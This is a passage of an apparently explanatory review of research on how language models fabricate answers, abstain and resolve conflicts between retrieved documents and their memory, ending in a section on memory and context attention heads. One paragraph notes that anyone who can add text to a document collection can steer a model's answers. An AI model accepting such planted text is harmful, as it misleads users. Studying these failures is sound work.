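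Longer prompts in RIKER also contain more documents. In the earlier study, the number rose from 110 at 32,000 tokens to 637 at 200,000. A model asked about a tenant who doesn't exist can then confuse that tenant with many more similar ones. The test can't separate this effect from the effect of length itself, and a single long contract might cause fewer errors than hundreds of short leases.

Small differences in these rates mean little. Two identical servers running Qwen3 235B at the same settings produced fabrication rates of 24.0% and 21.6%. The earlier study was much noisier because it had only about 11 trap questions at 32,000 tokens. Qwen3 Next fabricated answers 40.9% of the time in that study, against 7.04% in the larger one, and Roig attributed the high figure to the small number of questions.

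Roig wrote both studies alone and works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI systems to businesses. No one has yet confirmed the results with a different test. The documents are in English and tidier than most real files, without scanning errors or contradictions. Roig argues that a model that fails on such documents will fail on real ones, but the rates on real files could be higher or lower.

### Finding facts and declining to invent them

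Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air found about the same share of facts at 32,000 tokens, 90% and 91%. But Llama fabricated answers to half of the trap questions, whose answers were not in the documents, while GLM did so for about one in thirty. Testing the models only on answerable questions would not have shown this difference.

Qwen3 235B would do well on such a benchmark. On Nvidia hardware, at its least random setting, it answered 89% of all questions correctly and fabricated answers to 23% of the trap questions. The 89% includes the trap questions, so its accuracy on the other questions was higher. A company that chose this model for its fact-finding would get an invented answer nearly a quarter of the time when the documents didn't contain the answer.

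Roig concludes that finding facts and refusing to invent them are distinct abilities and only weakly correlated. They do seem distinct, but the correlation is not weak. In the published scores of the 35 models at 32,000 tokens, the correlation between the share of facts found and the fabrication rate is about −0.7, so models that find more facts usually fabricate less. However, the 15 models that found more than 90% of the facts had fabrication rates from 2% to 29%, so an individual model's fabrication rate can't be reliably judged from how many facts it finds.

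Larger models do not reliably fabricate less, either. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 8-billion-parameter model fabricated 40% of the time, the 70-billion model 50%, and the 405-billion model 27%. Roig suspects that training explains the differences between families, which would fit Kalai and colleagues' argument that ordinary scoring rewards guessing. But the RIKER studies did not examine how developers trained the models.

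### What temperature changes

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, and developers often choose this setting for factual work. Roig tested temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 in 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware. Zero gave the highest overall accuracy in 54 of them, but a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48. Roig infers from this that a temperature of zero can increase hallucination for most models.

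That inference doesn't follow, because "a higher temperature" covers three of the four settings. If temperature had no effect, one of those three would come out lowest in about 68 of 90 cases, ignoring ties. Zero came out lowest in 42 cases, almost twice as many as expected by chance. A developer who has to pick one setting without testing would probably still do best with zero, although the gain is likely to be small.

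Temperature had a stronger effect on endless output. At a temperature of zero, some models repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. With 128,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its responses at zero and 2% at 1.0. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the rate fell from 2.6% to 0.05%. Some randomness lets a model stop repeating a phrase. This is a good reason to raise the temperature for very long prompts, but endless repetition has little to do with fabrication.

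### Passages on the right subject

A search usually returns related material even when the answer is missing, which makes it harder for models to abstain. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that four models correctly declined to answer 81.9% of legal questions whose passages lacked the answer. The models easily rejected randomly chosen passages, but they declined only 74% to 77% of the time when given on-topic but insufficient passages from three ordinary search methods.

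Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, studied the same difficulty with newer models. Their questions are about the video game Minecraft, whose fan-written wiki records when each feature arrived. They asked models 300 questions about features documented after 31 March 2025, but let them search only the wiki pages as they stood on that date. One question is how much protection copper horse armor provides. The old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, so a search returns plenty of related text that doesn't contain the answer.

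Relevant documents can help a model recognise what it doesn't know, even when they don't contain the answer. Across 27 models, some tested both with and without reasoning, the average rate of correct abstention rose from 17.1% without documents to 56.4% with five retrieved passages. Joren and colleagues had found the opposite effect, but on questions that all had answers.

Part of the gain disappeared when models could request up to two further rounds of passages. Correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only slightly, from 68.5% to 69.3%. Asked about the Sulfur Cube, a creature missing from the old pages, GPT-OSS 120B abstained after one search, but after further searches it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. Thakur and colleagues can't tell whether the extra passages or the prompt that offered more searches caused the overall drop.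 Still, the example resembles what may happen in RIKER's longest prompts, which include many tenants similar to the missing one.

Thakur and colleagues count it as a failure when a model denies that an item exists, which is a common response. Qwen3 32B, for example, told the user that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and would therefore provide 0 points, when the real value is 4. The model did, in a sense, notice that the item was missing from its sources. Counting this as a failure seems fair, since the user gets a confident false statement, but the prompt never warned the models that the game might have changed. The findings about search still held when the researchers counted denials as abstentions instead.

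Larger models answered more questions correctly, but neither larger nor newer models were reliably better at abstaining. One small model trained specifically to abstain did so correctly 89.3% of the time, against 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the questions that had answers.

The proprietary models in *DeclineCraft* are small ones, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and comparable results for the flagship models of 2026 are hard to find. Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' test suggests that it usually abstains when its memory lacks a fact. That result does not show whether it also abstains when the prompt contains a page about a similar fact.

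A model can also notice that information is missing and answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that left out essential information. Some models recognised the omission but kept reasoning and gave a definite answer. This suggests that better detection alone won't solve the problem, although the study didn't test models on reading documents.

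### Telling a model to abstain

If a model notices the gap but answers anyway, an explicit instruction might help. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this on three small open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters: Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The 1,000 questions came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each question came with five passages, in up to four versions:

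- Supportive: all five passages are ones that the dataset marks as containing the answer.
- Degraded: three slots hold such passages, and the other two hold passages that the search ranked highly but that lack the answer.
- Missing: all five passages lack the answer.
- Misleading: one passage originally contained the answer, but a program has replaced it with a wrong one of the same type. The other four lack the answer.

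For example, the program changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer" in a passage for the question of who sang "I'm gonna run away from you". It could make a clean replacement for 532 of the 1,000 questions, so only those have a misleading version.

When told to abstain if the context lacked enough information, each of the three models answered at most 1% of the questions whose answer was missing. Without this instruction, Phi-4-mini answered 26.7% of such questions from Natural Questions. The other two rarely answered even without it, perhaps because every prompt required the model to fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain".

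The RIKER study also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which fabricated answers to 40% of the trap questions at 32,000 tokens. In Setiawan's study, the passages came to at most 1,500 tokens, and the model had to choose explicitly between answering and abstaining. The questions differ too, so the comparison is rough, but the same model can apparently fabricate answers rarely or often depending on how a developer sets up the task.

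The misleading passages produced very different results. These are the averages over the three models and two question sets, in percent.

| Instruction or check | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with supportive passages |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2 | 91.7 |
| Abstain if information is insufficient | 41.6 | 79.3 |
| Reason about sufficiency, then decide | 37.8 | 78.5 |
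| Abstain if memory gives a different answer | 13.3 | 33.4 |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts memory | 14.0 | 54.7 |

The simple instruction reduced the number of answers to misleading passages by less than a third. It also made the models decline more often when the passages were good, and nearly half of the answers lost that way had been correct. The reasoning instruction added little, but this was a poor test of reasoning because the required output format made the models state their decision before writing any reasoning.

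Setiawan describes the result as a collapse of abstention, but it is equally a case of models following their instructions, which were to answer using only the provided context and to abstain if it didn't contain enough information. A passage naming Anne Archer as the singer contains enough information to answer, but the information is wrong, as it is in the tile company's old handbook. An instruction to abstain when the answer is missing can't protect against either.

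With the simple instruction, models answered about 63% of the Natural Questions items despite the misleading passage, but only 20% of the HotpotQA ones. Setiawan suggests that a false name in HotpotQA often breaks the chain of facts the question depends on, which makes the problem easier to notice. The design probably contributes too, because HotpotQA questions need two passages, and the misleading version contains an altered copy of one and leaves out the other. In many of those cases the text was insufficient, and the models may have abstained for that reason.

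The last two rows of the table show checks that compare the passages with the model's answer from memory. Both checks caught most of the misleading passages but also threw out many correct answers, because a small model's memory is often wrong. When Setiawan tried the passage check for Llama on Natural Questions with the true answer in place of the model's own, the share of correct answers lost with supportive passages fell from 30.5% to 1.1%. So the check works well with supportive passages if it has the true answer, but a real system doesn't have that answer.

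Across the five approaches, the models gave 2,350 answers to questions with misleading passages. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted wrong answer and 4.3% matched the correct one. The remaining 36.2% matched neither, though a few may have been correct answers in different words, since the scoring required a match with the reference answer.

Without any passages, the three models answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly, so for most of the questions they had no correct memory for the false passage to contradict. The 4.3% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that models give up their own knowledge when a document contradicts it.

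## What models do when the document contradicts their memory

The third assumption is that a model follows the text over its memory when the two conflict. Setiawan's study could hardly test this, because its small models rarely had a correct memory to override. Other studies have used questions that the models could already answer, or recorded each model's answer and then contradicted it.

### Swapping one name for another

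Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, devised a now-standard experiment. They took questions whose answer is a name, a date or a number, each with a passage containing the answer. A program replaced every mention of the answer with a different one of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in April 1917. When asked who the US fought in World War I, the model still answered Germany.

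The researchers mainly tested T5, a Google model that they had trained on question sets. They kept only the questions that it answered correctly with the original passage, then calculated a memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of altered passages for which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share for which it gives the substitute. Suppose a model reads 100 altered passages and gives the original answer for 20, the substitute for 50 and something else for 30. Its memorization ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or 29%, and its context-following rate is 50%.

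The ratio excludes answers that match neither source, and these were common. In a sample of 40 such answers, 19 appeared nowhere in the passage. One passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", and the model answered "the oiled bird". So when a document contradicts a model's memory, the model may make up an answer instead of using either source.

T5's ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared there, and 1.5% on new questions with new answers. The last figure is hard to interpret because a model that answers correctly with the original passage may have read the answer there without having known it before. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about low ratios in general.

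The ratio also rose with model size. On familiar answers, it went from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. This suggested that later, much larger models would ignore documents even more often.

### Fluent counter-evidence

Whether that prediction holds depends on how researchers write the false passage. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked eight models each question without a document and recorded each model's answer and the background it gave in support. They had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting a different answer, rather than editing an existing text. They dropped cases where the passage didn't clearly support its answer, and cases where a model changed its answer after reading its own background text. Each model then had to choose between the remembered answer, the passage's answer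 and "uncertain".

When all the evidence contradicted its memory, ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of 3.7%, which means it followed the evidence in about 96% of the cases in which it chose one or the other. This differs widely from Longpre's results, but it is one model's score on one set of questions, PopQA. The ratio was 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2.

The same models resisted passages made by swapping names, which points to the cause of the disagreement. For example, replacing "Washington D.C." with "London" produces a text in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. Given this text, ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. The rest of the passage still points to the original answer, whereas a passage written from scratch has no such clues. Xie and colleagues tested both kinds of passage on the same models, so the difference between T5 and newer models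 can't explain the result.

A replication by Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), *Memory vs. Context?*, supports the earlier findings. They tested 31 open models on false claims, such as London being the capital of Poland. Replacing the bare claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made the false answer more probable for every model, by a median of 19 percentage points.

Following the passage was often the right choice in Xie and colleagues' test, because when a model's remembered answer was wrong, the contradicting passage gave the true one. For example, ChatGPT remembered Martin Ransohoff as the producer of *The Cardinal*, and the passage correctly named Otto Preminger. ChatGPT answered 44.4% of the questions wrongly from memory before the researchers filtered them, so many of the passages it followed were probably correct.

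Models followed contradicting evidence much less when the prompt also contained a passage that agreed with their memory. With one passage on each side, the memorization ratio was 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4. Even when two passages contradicted its memory and only one agreed, GPT-4 answered from memory half the time. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports much lower ratios for a model trained to read many passages at once, below 3.6% on one question set and below 8.5% on another, provided that the search reliably found the answer.

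Real documents often mention the answer a model remembers. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, summarise work by Kortukov and colleagues on more realistic documents. Models corrected their answers more reliably than artificial tests had suggested, but they were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the text. This could easily happen with the tile company's new handbook. If it states that the limit "rises from five days to ten", a model that remembers five would be more likely to keep that answer, even though the handbook is correct.

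### Two opposite mistakes

A model can keep a wrong memory when the passage is right, or give up a correct memory when the passage is wrong. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured how often models make each mistake on 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. They altered the answers in the passages, with changes that ranged from slight to absurd. The models tested are now old, but the comparison is still useful. The table gives percentages of the cases in which either the passage or the model's memory was right, but not both.

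| Model | Kept a wrong memory against a correct passage | Gave up a correct memory for a wrong passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.2 | 31.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.1 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.4 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 60.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 | 4.1 | 52.9 |

The first column shows how often a model answered from memory even though the prompt contained the correct text, which is the failure that matters most here. This was rare for all six models. When the passage was correct, five of them more often gave an answer that matched neither the passage nor their memory. GPT-4o, for example, repeated its wrong answer from memory in 4.1% of the cases with a correct passage and gave a third answer in 5.6%.

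The figures in the second column are much larger, which is a reason to train or instruct models to rely more on their memory. Doing so would also affect the cases where the passage is right, because the model isn't told which of the two situations it is in.

Wu and colleagues' remedy had this side effect. They compared the model's confidence in its answers with and without the passage, adjusted for its usual confidence in each setting, and kept the remembered answer if its adjusted confidence was higher. This reduced the share of all test cases in which GPT-4o gave up a correct memory from 30.4% to 10.7%, but raised the share in which it kept a wrong memory from 2.1% to 8.5%. (The starting rates are half those in the table because they cover both kinds of case together.) Overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%.

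The gain depends on how often the passages are wrong. ClashEval weights the two kinds of case equally, and Wu and colleagues warn that its rates do not describe ordinary use. With the GPT-4o figures, the rule stops reducing total mistakes once the passage is right in more than about three-quarters of the disagreements. If a company's documents were right in 95 of 100 disagreements, the rule would raise total mistakes from about 7 to about 17. The company would do better with a model that simply follows the documents.

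### A lone document and a prior answer

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier studies disagree because they set up the conflict in three ways, called regimes. In the first, the prompt contains a document but not the model's own answer, and the quality of the document matters most. In the second, the prompt also contains the model's answer, and how well known the fact is matters most. In the third, the instruction determines which source the model should use.

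The study used 450 PopQA questions, mostly about creative works, and paired each with a false sentence. For an obscure film by Gus Trikonis, the sentence names David Nutter as the director. Three closed models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and two open-weight ones (DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) received the questions in six forms:

- Bare question: there is no document. This records the model's own answer.
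- Lone document: the false sentence comes first, followed by the question.
- Reminder: a single message tells the model what it answered before, then gives the false sentence and the question.
- Prior answer: the conversation contains the question and the model's own answer from an earlier turn. The next message begins "New source disagrees", then gives the false sentence and repeats the question.
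- Document only: the model must answer from the document and use no prior knowledge.
- Own knowledge: the model must answer from its own knowledge, with a warning that the document may contain errors.

The first three forms took 2,250 calls each, one for each question with each model. The fourth took 2,220, because Jeripity Venkata excluded six questions. The last two used 100 questions each and took 1,000 calls together. The six forms took 9,970 calls in total. The table shows how often each model gave the document's false answer, in percent.

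| Model | Lone document | Reminder | Prior answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 |

When given only one document, four of the five models almost always followed it, even though it was a single unsupported sentence. This refines Xie and colleagues' explanation. Models apparently follow a false claim even without a fluent, detailed passage around it, as long as no nearby text points to the true answer.

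When they had already given an answer, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the contradicting document about 85% of the time, but the other models varied widely. DeepSeek followed the document 53.4% of the time, and another 25.5% of its responses matched neither the document nor its earlier answer.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the model's commitment to its earlier answer. That may be right, but only the two-turn version contains the words "New source disagrees". This phrase points out the conflict, which might make the model more cautious even if it isn't committed to its earlier answer. A version that includes the earlier answer but omits the phrase would separate the two effects.

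Either way, the order of a conversation could matter in practice. A user who asks about vacation days and then pastes in the handbook creates the two-turn situation. Fan and colleagues had already found that models carry incorrect references from their own earlier answers into later turns. Pasting the document before asking anything is an easy precaution.

The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and all its documents are false, whereas the third assumption is about correct documents. In ClashEval, GPT-4o gave the passage's answer in 90.3% of cases when only the passage was right and in 60.8% when only the model's memory was right. This gap suggests that tests with false documents underestimate how often models follow correct ones, although the two groups contain different questions and some of the false values were absurd.

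### Better-known subjects

Jeripity Venkata divided the questions into three equal groups by their subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, a rough measure of how often the subject appeared in a model's training data. Subjects in the least-known group had 27 to 373 views, and those in the best-known group had 2,893 to 492,490. These are the context-following rates after a prior answer, in percent.

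| Model | Least known | Middle | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3 | 88.0 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 | 86.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0 | 97.3 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4 | 52.0 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6 | 78.7 | 53.8 |

In the paper's results, GPT-5.5 follows false documents 71.0% of the time for the best-known group of facts and 94.6% of the time for the least-known group. The discussion section, however, gives 94.6% as the rate for well-known facts.

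A logistic regression describes the decline without dividing the questions into groups. It models the odds of following the document, which are the chance of following it divided by the chance of keeping the remembered answer:

ln(odds) = α + β · ln(views + 1)

For Claude, β is −0.391. The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but the rates in the table fit a natural logarithm much better than a base-ten one.

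Suppose Claude follows the document 90% of the time for some subject, so the odds are 9 to 1. For a subject with ten times as many views, the logarithm of views is higher by ln(10), or about 2.303, which multiplies the odds by e^(−0.391 × 2.303), or about 0.41. The new odds are about 3.7 to 1, so Claude would follow the document about 79% of the time, with a range of roughly 73% to 83% based on the 95% confidence interval for β. Another tenfold increase in views would lower the rate to about 60%. But if the starting rate were 99%, the first tenfold increase would lower it only to about 98%.

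Models were also correct more often about subjects with more page views. The regression doesn't account for whether the original answer was correct, so it can't separate the effect of a subject's fame from the effect of the model having the right answer. Claude answered only 52% of the 450 questions correctly from memory, and DeepSeek 40%, so in many cases where a model followed the document, it replaced one wrong answer with another. In the reminder version, Llama followed the document for 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong from memory, but for only 56.6% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no clear difference.

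Llama was also the only model that resisted a single document much more often when the subject was well known. It followed 94.7% of the sentences about the least-known subjects and 72.0% of those about the best-known. Jeripity Venkata found that Llama resisted mostly because it had memorized the facts, but sometimes because the sentence was absurd. One such sentence named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king, as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

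Fouilhé and colleagues, who measured popularity by how often country names appear in ordinary text, found that it had an effect in only 17 of their 31 open models. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and in Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rarely mentioned countries firmly, so frequency stops mattering. They also acknowledge that their word counts may not match the companies' training data.

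Larger models relied more on memory overall in these tests, as Longpre and colleagues also found, but further training had inconsistent effects. Averaged over six kinds of fact, it reduced reliance on memory by 12.7 points in the Qwen3 family. In the Ministral-3 family, the version trained to follow instructions relied on memory 20.9 points more than the base model, while the reasoning version relied on it 5.0 points less. A developer can't assume that a newer or larger model will follow documents more closely.

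### Naming the source to trust

In Jeripity Venkata's study, an explicit instruction had a larger effect than popularity or a prior answer. When told to use only the document, all five models always gave its answer rather than the remembered one, excluding responses that gave neither. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and Gemini 11.8%. Gemini had previously followed documents almost without exception, so the instruction changed its default behaviour. Llama and DeepSeek responded much less to the instruction, still following the document 50.6% and 70.8% of the time.

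Popularity still mattered under the own-knowledge instruction. Llama gave the false answer for 55.9% of the least-known subjects and 27.3% of the best-known.

The instruction probably worked so well because the task was simple. Sun and colleagues gave models whole passages and asked them to write an explanation before choosing one of four answers. When GPT-5.2 was told to answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with one that contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% with one that contradicted it plausibly. So a clear instruction to use memory may fail when the passage is convincing. However, the plausible passages came from datasets where a question can have more than one acceptable answer, and the score counts any answer except the model's original one as wrong.

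The wording of a prompt can matter even when it names no source. Fouilhé and colleagues compared a plain question about a country's capital with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Both prompts contained the same false claim, but the probability of Qwen3-14B giving the remembered answer differed by up to 95 percentage points. A context-following rate measured with one prompt may therefore predict little about how the same model behaves in a product that uses a different prompt.

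These results suggest that an assistant that answers from company files should be explicitly instructed to use them. In the tests with single sentences, this instruction removed almost all reliance on memory. It also removed the model's resistance to false documents, so its safety depends on how accurate the files are.

### An outdated manual, a typing error and a novel

A context-following rate counts the document's answer as a success, whatever the document is. Three cases show where that measure fits badly.

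When the tile company's old handbook is in the prompt, answering "five" raises the rate but misinforms the employee. Trusting memory would help only if the model's memory were newer than the document, and more often the document is newer. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of Argentina, world champions in men's football from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final would still remember Argentina as the champions.

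A model's memory can also contain both an older and a newer version of a fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes cases in which a model gives an outdated answer by default, although researchers can recover the newer one from it. When the model's answer disagrees with the document, either one may be out of date.

Adding a new handbook to a collection doesn't necessarily help if the old one is still there. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that a model often repeated an outdated fact from an old text even though the correction was in the same prompt. Removing the old handbook is more reliable than relying on the model to use the new one.

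A model's memory is better used to catch typing errors in a document. ClashEval includes a question about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the source document gives as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. When Wu and colleagues changed the document's figure to 300 mg, GPT-4o rejected it and still answered 20 mg, but when they changed it to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg.

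GPT-4o was right to reject 300 mg, but its replacement was also wrong. It would have been more useful to report the source's figure and warn that it looked about ten times too high. The model accepted the smaller error, which a tired reader could also miss. Across the ClashEval questions, models used a document's value less often the further it was from their own answer. This tendency filters out gross errors, but it would also filter out unusual values that are correct. If the tile company really let employees carry over 60 days, a model could mistake the rule for a misprint.

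When the document is fiction, the model should follow it completely. Suppose a novelist pastes in a chapter set in a Poland whose capital is London and asks where the parliament meets. The model should answer London. The story doesn't really conflict with the model's memory, because the two are about different worlds, and a warning about Warsaw would only be a nuisance.

Models follow a document that contradicts their memory less reliably than the perfect scores with Jeripity Venkata's document-only prompt suggest. Sun and colleagues wrote implausible passages, including one in which a witch's dance party carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. Although GPT-5.2 was told to ignore its own beliefs and use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower on these passages than on ones that agreed with its memory. The conflict had little effect when the task was to copy a sentence from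 the passage. A novelist checking a detail may therefore get a more reliable answer by asking for the relevant sentence than by asking about the plot.

### When memory should win

Longpre and colleagues argue that a model reading a document should answer from it, because facts change after training and users can't check an answer against the document if the model answered from memory. Wu and colleagues object that models should not blindly repeat what they are given. They point to Google's AI search summaries, which told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had found satirical or mistaken pages.

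Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different collections in mind. A company's current contracts are nearly always a better authority on their own terms than a model's memory, but a page from the open web may not be a better authority on a drug dose. Similarly, in the calculation with GPT-4o's error rates, trusting memory more helped only when at least about a quarter of the disagreements between memory and passage came from wrong passages.

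Sun and colleagues argue that the task should determine whether a model relies on the document or its memory. A model asked to summarise a report should give the report's claims, while a model asked to check it for mistakes should use outside knowledge. This seems right, but many requests don't specify which source to use. An employee who asks how many vacation days carry over wants the current rule and probably hasn't thought about which source it comes from.

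Security is another reason not to always follow the document. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* reports that when an update named the question, its model accepted false values nearly as readily as true ones. Anyone who can add text to the collection can then change the answers. Jeripity Venkata proposes instructing the model to check documents against its memory, which might offer some protection, but did not test this against deliberate attacks. The instruction would also bring back the opposite mistake, where the model rejects a correct document because its memory is wrong.

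Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* that the model should tell the user about the conflict instead of silently choosing a source. This would work well for the outdated manual and the typing error, because the user often has information that the model lacks, such as when the company last changed its rules. Xie and colleagues similarly suggest that search products cite their sources and leave the final judgment to the user.

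Models disclose such conflicts too rarely for users to rely on being warned. Luo and colleagues chose 86 questions in psychology, economics and health that five recent models could answer reliably from memory, then generated documents supporting a wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test that also included two older question sets, only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. In more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from the document, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, whose errors a reader is least likely to catch alone.

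Models also differed in how they handled the conflict once they detected it. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused the task. Some models mentioned the conflict in their reasoning trace but not in the answer. The researchers used no system prompt, so developers who ask for disclosure in one might get it more often.

In the multiple-choice test, every model that flagged a conflict was much more likely to keep its remembered answer, which was always right because the contradicting documents were all false. If a model behaves the same way with a correct new handbook, training it to flag conflicts could also make it give the old limit more often. This study can't measure that effect, so researchers would have to repeat the test with correct documents and wrong memories.

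## How memory overrides a passage inside the network

A model that answers from memory despite a contradicting passage has often still processed the passage. Researchers have found that in small open models, the remembered answer and the passage's answer both gain strength from layer to layer until one ends up with the higher score. This work requires access to a model's weights, so none of it covers closed models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude.

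### From prompt to output

Suppose a prompt contains the invented sentence "BMW's head office is in Hamburg", followed by the question "Which city is BMW's head office in?" The model learned in training that the answer is Munich.

The model first turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. A stack of layers then updates these lists. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, and Pythia 6.9B, a later open model, has 32. Each layer adds two contributions to the hidden state x of a token:

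x_new = x_old + a + m

The first contribution, a, comes from attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head gives each earlier token a weight and adds information from the tokens with the highest weights to the current token's hidden state. The second, m, comes from a feed-forward layer, which works on one token at a time. The layer adds associations learned in training, so researchers often treat feed-forward layers as the place where a model stores facts. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's hidden state to give every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities.

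For the BMW question, the steps are roughly these:

1. In the early layers, the feed-forward layers enrich the hidden state of "BMW" with what the model learned about the company, which may include cars, Bavaria and Munich.
2. In the middle layers, attention heads carry the question to the final token, first that it asks for a head office and then that the company is BMW.
3. In the later layers, some heads copy "Hamburg" from the sentence to the final token, while others extract "Munich" from the enriched hidden state of "BMW".
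4. The contributions add up. If Hamburg ends with a score of 15 and Munich with 14, Hamburg is e^(15−14), or about 2.7, times as likely as Munich. If other heads take 2 points off Hamburg's score, Munich becomes 2.7 times as likely, and the model will probably answer from memory.

The scores are made up, but GPT-2 produces scores of about this size. The first three steps follow *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024).

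### Memory heads and context heads

Jin and colleagues studied two early open models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They gave each model a false sentence such as "The capital of France is Rome" and asked for the capital, using only countries whose capital the model knew.

They then disabled parts of the network and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. Disabling the early feed-forward layers had a large effect, while disabling the late ones had almost none. The attention heads in the middle and late layers were crucial at the final token.

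The next experiment stopped the final token from receiving information from particular words in the prompt. In cases where GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking the false capital made the remembered answer more likely, as expected, but blocking the country's name in the false sentence made it less likely. So the false sentence had been helping the model recall the true capital. Similarly, a passage about BMW's new head office contains the word "BMW", which helps the model recall Munich.

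GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads. Jin and colleagues ranked them by how much they contributed to answers from memory and to answers from the passage, and called the top 5% in each ranking memory heads and context heads. To measure a head's influence more precisely, they ran the model once on the normal prompt and once with the passage's answer replaced by a meaningless token. They then repeated the normal run with that head's output taken from the altered run and all other heads held fixed, so any change in the result had to come from that head.

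Finally, they switched off the most influential heads by setting their output to zero. The table shows how often three of the models gave the passage's answer to the questions about capitals, in percent.

| Model | All heads on | Context heads off | Memory heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 40.8 | 0.6 | 68.9 |
| GPT-J | 62.5 | 1.6 | 99.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7 | 1.2 | 97.4 |

These effects are very large, but Jin and colleagues measured them on questions about capitals, which they had also used to choose the heads. Turning off the same heads had smaller effects on some other subjects. GPT-2 XL rose from 62.8% to 75.7% on questions about which country something belongs to, and GPT-J rose from 56.8% to 64.9% on questions about continents.

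The effect also held for longer passages. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the false sentences about capitals as short documents, Llama 2 7B gave the document's answer only 4.0% of the time, and an instruction to use the document did not help. Switching off the memory heads raised the rate to 73.4%.

An answer that matches a model's memory may still be copied from the text. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL two sentences, one with a country's true capital and one with a false capital, and it chose the true one 97.6% of the time. But it no longer extracted the capital from the country's name and instead copied it from the sentence that agreed with its memory. This may be why models hold on to a remembered answer more often when it appears in the text. A model that gives the tile company's old limit may have copied it from a mention in the new handbook.

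### Lowering the score of the copied word

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found that the most important heads favoring the memorized answer do something other than retrieve a fact, despite what the name "memory head" suggests. They gave GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model could complete with either "Google" or "Apple".

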